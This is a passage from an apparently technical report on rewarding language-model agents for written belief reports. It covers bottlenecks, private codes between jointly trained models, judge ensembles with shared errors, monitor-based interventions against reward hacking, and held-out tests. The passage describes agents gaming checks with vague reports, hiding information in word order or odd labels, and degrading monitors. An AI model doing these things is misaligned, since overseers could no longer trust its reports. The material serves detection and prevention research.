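A developer can discourage empty reports by hiding the history from the policy, so that the agent loses anything it has learned but leaves out of the report. Lidayan and colleagues (2025) call this a belief bottleneck. The policy in their system, ABBEL, acts on the stated belief alone.

Agent-BRACE's bottleneck is weaker because its policy model also sees the newest observation. The table adds a full bottleneck to the earlier example of an agent that may lift three cups and always reports "any cup".

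| What the policy sees | Success with "any cup" every time |
|---|---|
| The report only | 25% |
| The report and the latest lift | 78% |
| The full history | 100% |

An agent that names the remaining cups succeeds every time under all three arrangements. Compared with that agent, an empty report lowers the success rate by 75 percentage points under a full bottleneck, but by only 22 if the policy also sees the latest lift.

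Agent-BRACE had a higher average success rate than a model that Singh and colleagues trained to choose actions directly, without a belief. Hiding the history could have lowered Agent-BRACE's success, because the agent permanently loses any fact that the report omits. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| System | Average, Qwen2.5-3B | Average, Qwen3-4B | Cooking, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
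| Untrained model | 4.7 | 65.3 | 69.5 |
| Trained to act directly | 58.3 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 | 69.0 |
| MEM1 | 37.3 | 45.0 | 10.0 |
| PABU | 59.5 | 62.7 | 32.5 |

Like Agent-BRACE, MEM1 and PABU replace the full history with something shorter. With Qwen3-4B, all three did worse on the Cooking games than the untrained model, though Agent-BRACE was only half a point behind. A likely reason is that cooking depends on details the agent reads once and needs much later, but Singh and colleagues didn't test this. Agent-BRACE also averaged 45 steps in these games, compared with 32 for the model trained to act directly. It needs a second model and a judge during training, but the policy's prompt stays about the same length however long the episode lasts.

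A bottleneck still leaves open a subtler problem, which is that the report has to be informative only to the policy.

### Private codes

Two models that train together could develop a private code, using words with a meaning that a human reader wouldn't see. Suppose the belief model always lists all four cups but puts the remaining ones first. After lifts of cups 1 and 3, it writes "2, 4, 1 or 3". A reader takes this to mean "any cup", while the policy learns to lift one of the first two. Four cups can be listed in 24 orders, and only 15 different sets of cups could remain, so the order alone is enough to encode every case. The agent would succeed every time, even though its reports would appear to rule out no cups.

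The certainty labels leave even more room, since a report with nine claims and seven possible labels for each allows 7⁹ combinations, or about 40 million. A judge that scores each claim for truth would limit this room, because a badly wrong label loses half a mark. In a system with a bottleneck, the task reward already keeps the report informative, so the belief reward instead helps keep the report's plain meaning true.

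Nobody has reported a private code in Agent-BRACE, and the beliefs that Singh and colleagues print are readable. Both models start from the same language model, and the belief model first learns from another model's plain-English examples, so ordinary English works from the beginning. To develop an elaborate code, both models would have to change together without hurting success along the way.

A mild version is more plausible. The belief model labelled many true claims "unknown", probably in part because it was rewarded for using a variety of labels. A policy trained on these reports could learn that "unknown" usually means "true", and so act correctly on a label that would mislead anyone else. Singh and colleagues found that training both models together worked much better than training only the policy, but the gain could come from more useful beliefs, from the two models using odd labels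 in the same way, or from both.

Two tests could help to separate these explanations. In the first, another model rewords and reorders each report before the policy reads it. If success falls, some of the information was probably in the wording or the order. Doing this throughout training would also make such codes hard to learn, but it would add a model call to every turn and lose some detail. Rewording wouldn't expose a policy that treats "unknown" as "true", because a faithful paraphrase would keep the label's meaning. To test for that, the developer could give the reports to a policy that had never trained with this belief model and see whether it does worse.

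### Leaving the report unscored

A developer can also leave the agent's reports unscored, which removes the incentive to write ones that merely pass the check. In RLVB's main version, for example, the reports "2 or 4" and "any cup" earn the same reward if the agent then lifts cup 2.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders don't have access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. As with RLVB's unscored line, the model gets no reward for writing reasoning that a grader would score highly.

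Training can still change an unscored report, because RLVB's update reinforces the whole turn, including any unjustified doubt the agent states before a cautious action.

Sin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with two variants of RLVB, the usual one and an on-policy one in which the model learns from its own current behaviour. On the tabletop puzzles, when the evidence already settled the answer, the model still named several answers in its line on 46% of turns in the usual version and 62% in the on-policy version. The on-policy version ended half of its HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 18% for the usual version. Both variants reward the action, yet their lines differed a good deal, so leaving a report unscored doesn't keep it as it was before training.

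A gradient mask could reduce this side effect by excluding the belief line from the update. The action would still come after the line, so training could teach the agent to act on what it had written. The update would no longer reinforce a line simply because a good action followed it, although training on the action would still have some effect on the line because the same weights produce both. Sin and colleagues didn't test this combination.

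The main drawback of leaving reports unscored is that nothing directly pushes them to improve. On HiddenGames, adding the belief term raised the share of exact lines from 46% to 70% for Qwen3-VL-8B but lowered it from 60% to 53% for Qwen3.5-4B. A developer who drops the belief reward avoids one source of empty reports but may also lose some accuracy.

### Computing the belief outside the model

If a separate program supplies the posterior, as *Belief-State Engine* proposes, the agent can't replace it with an empty belief. The agent's reward may still depend on how it uses the posterior, but it can't raise that reward by changing the posterior.

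This could correct a weakness that RLVB leaves in place. On HiddenGames, the agents trained with RLVB got about a third of their answers wrong when the evidence was already sufficient, mostly because they misread what they had seen. A program that received the simulator's observations directly would not misread a picture of a cup, but the agent might still not use the accurate belief it was given.

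As with RLVB's check, someone has to supply the rules of the environment. The number of possible states can also become unmanageable. A six-by-six Minesweeper board with six mines has 1,947,792 possible layouts, which a program can list. An eight-by-eight board with ten mines has about 151 billion, so a program would need a shortcut or an approximation. For a web search or a large software project, nobody knows the full list of hidden states or the probability of each observation.

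Outside a simulator, a language model may also have to turn text or images into inputs for the program. If it reports that cup 3 was empty when it wasn't, the program will calculate the wrong posterior. If training rewards the model for inputs that pass a check, it could learn to pass without reporting accurately, which is the original problem at an earlier step.

An external belief also shows only what the evidence supports, not what the agent has noticed or is about to do. A developer who wants to predict an agent's mistakes may need the agent's own report in the cases where it differs from the posterior.

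### Cutting off episodes that have drifted

T3 is a training method that cuts an episode short when the agent's beliefs appear to have drifted too far, rather than rewarding accurate beliefs. The cut keeps the agent from being trained on a long stretch of confused actions. For example, an agent might search sensibly for five steps and then return to the same empty box 20 times. If T3 cuts the episode after three of those visits, the sensible steps make up five of the eight steps used for training, instead of five of 25.

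Cutting episodes short could also limit the gains from stalling if a developer combined it with a belief reward. In the earlier example, an agent that repeats "look" for 30 steps earns 15.7w, while one that explores and succeeds earns 0.66 + 4.9w. If the episode ended after three steps without new evidence, the stalling agent would earn about 2.9w, which is less than the explorer earns at any weight. But an agent could still avoid the cut by filling the episode with easy tests that looked enough like progress.

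It is hard to tell drift from a slow search. In Pro-Worlds, the games that show a large picture through a small window, only about one move in twenty adds evidence. If those moves were spread at random, any three moves in a row would have an 86% chance of adding none, so a rule that suits the cup task would end most of these episodes almost at once. A looser rule would keep more of the confused steps. Cutting episodes short also gives the agent less practice at recovering from a false belief, because training leaves out the steps in which it might have recovered.

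## Several checkers, and checks kept out of training

If a check accepts uninformative reports, masking the claims or separating the rewards won't fix it. Developers can score each report with several checkers, hoping that an uninformative report that passes one will fail the others. They can also keep some checks out of the reward, so that the agent isn't trained to pass them.

### Combining several scores

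Researchers call a group of checkers that score the same output an ensemble. There are three common ways to turn its scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, so that one low score is enough to hold the reward down
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, such as the standard deviation of the scores or a multiple of their variance

| Report | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
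|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fools one checker | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging the checkers' scores ranks the report that fools one checker above the accurate report, while taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement ranks it below. None of these rules helps against a report that fools all three checkers.

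Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger one in place of human judgment. They used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. As they searched through more answers, the larger model's score for the chosen answer never fell with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall with the mean when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

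In reinforcement learning with PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced the problem. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model removed it. Without an ensemble, this penalty had to be 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment used the larger model as its standard for a good answer. If that model shared a mistaken preference with the small models, answers that exploited the mistake would have counted as improvements.

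### Mistakes that all the checkers make

If three checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same false claim 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But one false claim in ten might be of a kind that every checker misses. The table shows how often all of them miss a false claim when each checker's overall miss rate stays at 20%.

| Number of checkers | Independent mistakes | One false claim in ten fools them all |
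|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

No number of similar checkers brings the last column below 10%.

The 10% miss rate applies only before training. If a claim must pass every checker, a false claim that passes only one or two gets no reward, so training reinforces only the false claims that pass them all. When those grow from 10% to 90% of the agent's false claims, the ensemble misses at least 90% of them, even though the checkers haven't changed.

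Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, saw reward models fail together in this way. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. In one summarisation test, the answers they selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

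But the researchers found five flaws that every member of the ensemble rewarded. Assistants began to format about half of their answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves a model towards kinds of text unlike the reward models' training data, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

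Of these habits, saying less when rewarded for accuracy is the most similar to giving an uninformative belief report. Each reward model correctly rated a short summary with no figures as having few errors.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Language models from different companies might seem independent enough to avoid this, but several measurements suggest otherwise. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

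effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, so a correlation of 0.4 limits any panel to 2.5 effective votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The 100 people who labelled each item were also divided on some of these, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible answers.

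In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked product descriptions for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
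| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, even though they came from different companies. Adding weaker models provided more independent evidence but didn't always improve the verdict. On one test, the three leading models scored 93.3% by majority vote and the mixed panel scored 91.5%. On another, the mixed panel did better.

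These studies measured judges on fixed sets of answers. Training can push a model toward answers that the judges get wrong, so the effective number of votes probably overstates the protection a panel gives.

### What disagreement can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why a disagreement penalty doesn't solve the problem. In a simple version of their model, each of J judges makes an error with two parts. One part, c, is common to all the judges, and the other, u, is the judge's own. Then

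variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) ÷ J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) ÷ J

Adding judges reduces only the error that comes from u, which differs between judges, and disagreement measures only u. If every judge overrates a certain kind of report by the same amount, that error creates no disagreement to penalise.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the judges' shared error from their scores alone. If every judge gives "I will be closer to the garbage" 0.9, the report could be good and correctly scored, or poor and overrated by all of them. The developer needs evidence from outside the panel to tell which.

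Another difficulty with belief rewards is that an uninformative report may contain no error. "I will be closer to the garbage" is usually true, so a judge who checks for truth is right to accept it. Requiring more judges to agree can then make the problem worse. The table extends the earlier example of a detailed and a generic prediction to three judges, assuming their verdicts are independent.

| Rule | Detailed prediction passes | Generic prediction passes | Advantage of the generic one |
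|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Majority of three | 65% | 99% | 34 points |
| All three must accept | 22% | 86% | 64 points |

The minimum rule almost doubles the incentive to be vague, because a detailed claim gives each judge more to object to. A disagreement penalty has a similar effect, because judges are more likely to disagree about a detailed claim. This follows from the arithmetic, but the experiments with reward models did not test it on belief reports.

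The checkers on a panel can also all reject the same true claims. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The models had known most capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Strict judges doubted these answers, and one model learned to refuse to name 98% of the capitals it had known, on questions it had never trained on. Its judge had rejected only eleven correct answers of this kind among 750 training questions.

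Replacing the judge with a majority vote of five judges didn't help. The two models that Yue and Vance studied still gave up 85% and 95% of these capitals, because the judges shared the doubt. The models gave up only 9% and 11% when the reward came from a vote among each model's own answers, which the researchers collected before training and kept fixed. By analogy, judges who share a doubt about objects out of view could teach an agent to stop reporting them.

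Adding a different kind of checker may help more than adding another judge. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) trained models on mathematics, using an answer key for some problems and a judge for the rest. The combination worked best, and the answer key helped keep training on the judge's reward stable. For belief reports, the equivalent would be to combine a judge with a simulator's records or the posterior.

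These experiments concern ordinary answers, so they are indirect evidence about belief rewards. ReBel, VAGEN, Agent-BRACE and RLVB all score written beliefs without a panel of judges. A direct test would replace VAGEN's judge with a panel and count the generic statements before and after.

### Keeping a check out of the reward

A held-out check is a test of the stated belief whose result never enters the training reward. Scoring a random sample of claims doesn't hold out a check, because the sampled results still enter the reward. If a report makes ten claims and the developer scores one at random, the average reward is still the share of all ten that pass, so training pushes in the same direction as scoring all ten would, with more noise. Random sampling stops the agent from choosing which claims are tested, but the agent still trains on every kind of claim.

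Testing on new episodes is necessary too, because an agent can memorise what passes on a particular puzzle. Yue and Vance found that when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model repeated the mistake mostly on that question. On training questions, a model's own judge accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was 3 points. Habits of style, such as length, carried over more easily. When the reward favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A habit of writing generic reports should therefore show up in new episodes, if the test can detect it.

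A second judge kept out of training may also fail to detect that a model is exploiting the first. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming tasks with a loophole and penalised it when a monitor flagged an exploit. The monitor was either a judge or a probe that read the model's activations. In most runs, the model still ended up exploiting the loophole. In three of the runs with a judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that outputs that exploited one judge also did well on common benchmarks that rely on judges.

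Wong and colleagues then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct verdicts. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors of similar accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. With the 90% monitor, exploiting the loophole earned about 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would work.

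Other changes also helped. Stronger judges lost less accuracy during training, and models exploited the loophole less often when the training tasks were easier. Discarding flagged outputs instead of penalising them kept the model from changing its activations in ways that misled the probe. With the best combinations, exploits in two other tasks fell to about their original rate. But Wong and colleagues found no method that fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

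### Tests of whether the report follows the evidence

Another judge may share the training judge's mistakes, so a good held-out test uses information that a judge doesn't have. The most direct test changes the evidence. If the environment lifts cups 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 3, and the cylinder is under neither, the report should change from "2 or 4" to "1 or 3".

The developer can also change the hidden state without changing the evidence. After the agent lifts cups 1 and 3, the developer can move the cylinder from cup 2 to cup 4. The report should stay the same, since the agent has seen nothing new. If it changes by more than the usual variation between samples, the simulator is probably leaking the answer. In a simulated kitchen, the developer could move the mug from a countertop to a drawer and replay the same actions. Having the simulator produce the new observations is safer than editing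 the old text by hand, which can leave contradictions elsewhere in the history.

In another test, the developer asks questions that should be answerable from the report, such as "Is the cylinder under an even-numbered cup?" Each question goes to both the agent, which has its history, and a separate model that reads only the report.

| Reader of the report | The agent itself | Likely explanation |
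|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The report contains what the agent found out |
| Wrong | Right | The agent has information that it left out of the report |
| Wrong | Wrong | The agent missed the evidence or lost track of it |
| Right | Wrong | The agent doesn't use what it wrote |

The reader will sometimes be right without the report, because mugs are often on countertops. Giving the reader reports from other episodes shows how often it is right by chance.

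If the agent avoids a question by answering "unknown", the developer can block that answer. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", their model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had been refusing to name. Training had changed the model's answers but left most of its knowledge intact.

Where a simulator can compute the posterior, the developer can measure how much of the evidence reaches the report. Using a strictly proper score S, such as the Brier score:

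evidence share = [S(report) − S(prior)] ÷ [S(posterior) − S(prior)]

Each S is an average over the cylinder's possible positions. The Brier scores worked out earlier for two lifts (−0.5 for "2 or 4", −0.75 for "any cup" and −1 for "4") give evidence shares of 1, 0 and −1. The negative share means a reader would do better to ignore the guess "4". For a whole test set, the developer should add up the differences across episodes before dividing, because the denominator is close to zero in episodes with little evidence.

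Sin and colleagues also distinguish lines that are too wide, which keep an answer that the evidence excludes, from lines that are too narrow, which leave out an answer that is still possible. This helps identify the cause, since a vague shortcut produces wide lines and a reward for lucky guesses produces narrow ones.

A probe can look for information that the agent doesn't write down. The developer fits it to predict the posterior from the agent's activations just before each report, and tests it on new episodes. If the probe recovers "2 or 4" while the report reads "any cup", the information was available inside the model. Activations can contain such information. Yue and Vance fitted a probe to an untrained model using 750 labelled questions, and used it to decide when the model should answer. On two datasets this did about as well as training with the answer key, and on a third it did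 better.

A probe's success doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe extracts. The history is in the agent's prompt, so a powerful enough probe could compute the posterior itself. Using a simple probe reduces this risk. The developer should also fit a new probe for each version of the model and keep its outputs out of the reward, since Wong and colleagues saw activations shift when a probe's output triggered a penalty. Their probes detected exploits, and reading a detailed belief may be harder.

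### Consistency tests from forecasting

Forecasting researchers have developed tests that need neither a simulator nor the true answers. The tests check whether forecasts contradict each other, which can be done before the outcomes are known. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records in successive years. A record can only improve, but some of GPT-4's forecasts alternated between better and worse records.

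Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the cylinder being under an even-numbered cup and 0.6 to its being under an odd-numbered one. A trader can sell it a bet on each for 0.6, collecting 1.2 in total. Exactly one of the bets wins and pays 1, so the trader keeps 0.2 wherever the cylinder is. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores.

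A developer could ask a belief-rewarded agent such pairs of questions at any step, including in tasks where no posterior is available. But an agent that always gives every cup a probability of ¼ never contradicts itself. It also passes a test across time, which requires its current probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to give later. Consistency tests can expose careless reports, but the developer needs a separate test of whether the reports respond to evidence. Rewarding consistency could also weaken its link with accuracy, as can happen with majority votes.

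### How a held-out check wears out

A check kept out of the reward can still influence training if the developer uses it to choose between agents. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent, all with a true evidence share of 0.50, and keeps the one that scores best on a held-out test with a standard error of 0.05. The best score will be about 0.59 on average, or about 0.64 with 200 versions, although none of them is better than the others.

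Afrin and Shihab give a general limit on this effect. If a developer picks the best-scoring of K candidates and the errors in the scores have variance v, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2 × v × log K)

apart from any constant bias. The limit grows slowly, by 63% when K rises from 16 to 1,600. It applies under assumptions about how often large errors occur, and those assumptions have to keep holding as the search responds to earlier scores.

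A simulator can easily produce more test episodes, which reduce random error but don't correct a systematic mistake. If the held-out reader overrates reports written as lists, choosing between versions by its scores will favour lists however many episodes the test includes. The same thing happens when a developer reads the held-out results, changes the reward, and trains again. After several rounds, the reward is fitted to the held-out check, even though no training update used its score.

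A developer can slow this down by using one set of tests to make choices and using a second set only once, after the last choice. The second set should contain new kinds of question as well as new episodes, because new episodes alone would repeat any systematic mistake.

### A test plan

The three-way comparison suggested earlier for ReBel's predictions can be used for any belief reward. It compares the model after it has learned the report format, a version trained further on task success alone, and a version trained further on both task success and the belief reward. The two further-trained versions should use the same tasks and number of updates, and train long enough for a late collapse to appear. Each needs several runs because results vary with the random seed. Wong and colleagues ran each of their experiments ten times.

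In the cup task, for example, the check accepts any report that includes the right cup. The environment lifts two cups at random, and the test uses only the episodes in which neither hides the cylinder. One agent always names the two remaining cups, and the other always writes "any cup".

| Measure | Names the remaining cups | Always "any cup" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief reward | 1 | 1 |
| Belief reward after swapping reports between episodes | 0.5 | 1 |
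| Evidence share | 1 | 0 |
| Reports that change correctly when the lifts change | 100% | 0% |
| Reader picks the right cup from the report alone | 50% | 25% |

Both agents earn the full reward, but they differ on every other measure. The differences will be smaller in a real run. The developer would need about 800 episodes for each version to detect a fall in the reader's success rate from 50% to 45% at two standard errors.

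The clearest sign that reports pass the check without tracking the world would be a belief reward that rises during training while the evidence share stays flat or falls. The swapped score should rise along with the reward, because the reports increasingly fit any episode. If this happens only in the version trained with the belief reward, and in most of its runs, the belief reward is the likely cause. If the evidence share declines in the same way in the version trained on task success alone, reinforcement learning in general is the more likely cause. If the reports were already uninformative before reinforcement learning, the examples that taught the format are probably the cause.

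A low evidence share could also mean that the agent misreads what it sees. The developer can check by asking the agent for its best single guess. If the agent picks the right cup 50% of the time and the reader does so only 25% of the time, the agent has the information but leaves it out of its report. If both are right 25% of the time, training the agent to read observations better would be a more promising fix than changing the belief reward.

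The developer should also record how often the agent's actions reveal something new. If the belief reward rises while that rate falls, the agent may be earning the reward by choosing easy tests, even if each report is accurate for the little it has seen. The evidence share wouldn't reveal this, because it compares the report only with the evidence the agent chose to gather.

In a simulated kitchen with no exact posterior, the developer can still swap reports, move objects and question a reader. On the open web, the developer may be unable to change the hidden state, but could give the agent saved copies of pages with one fact altered. If the agent reads an altered page and still reports the original fact, its report doesn't reflect the evidence on that point.
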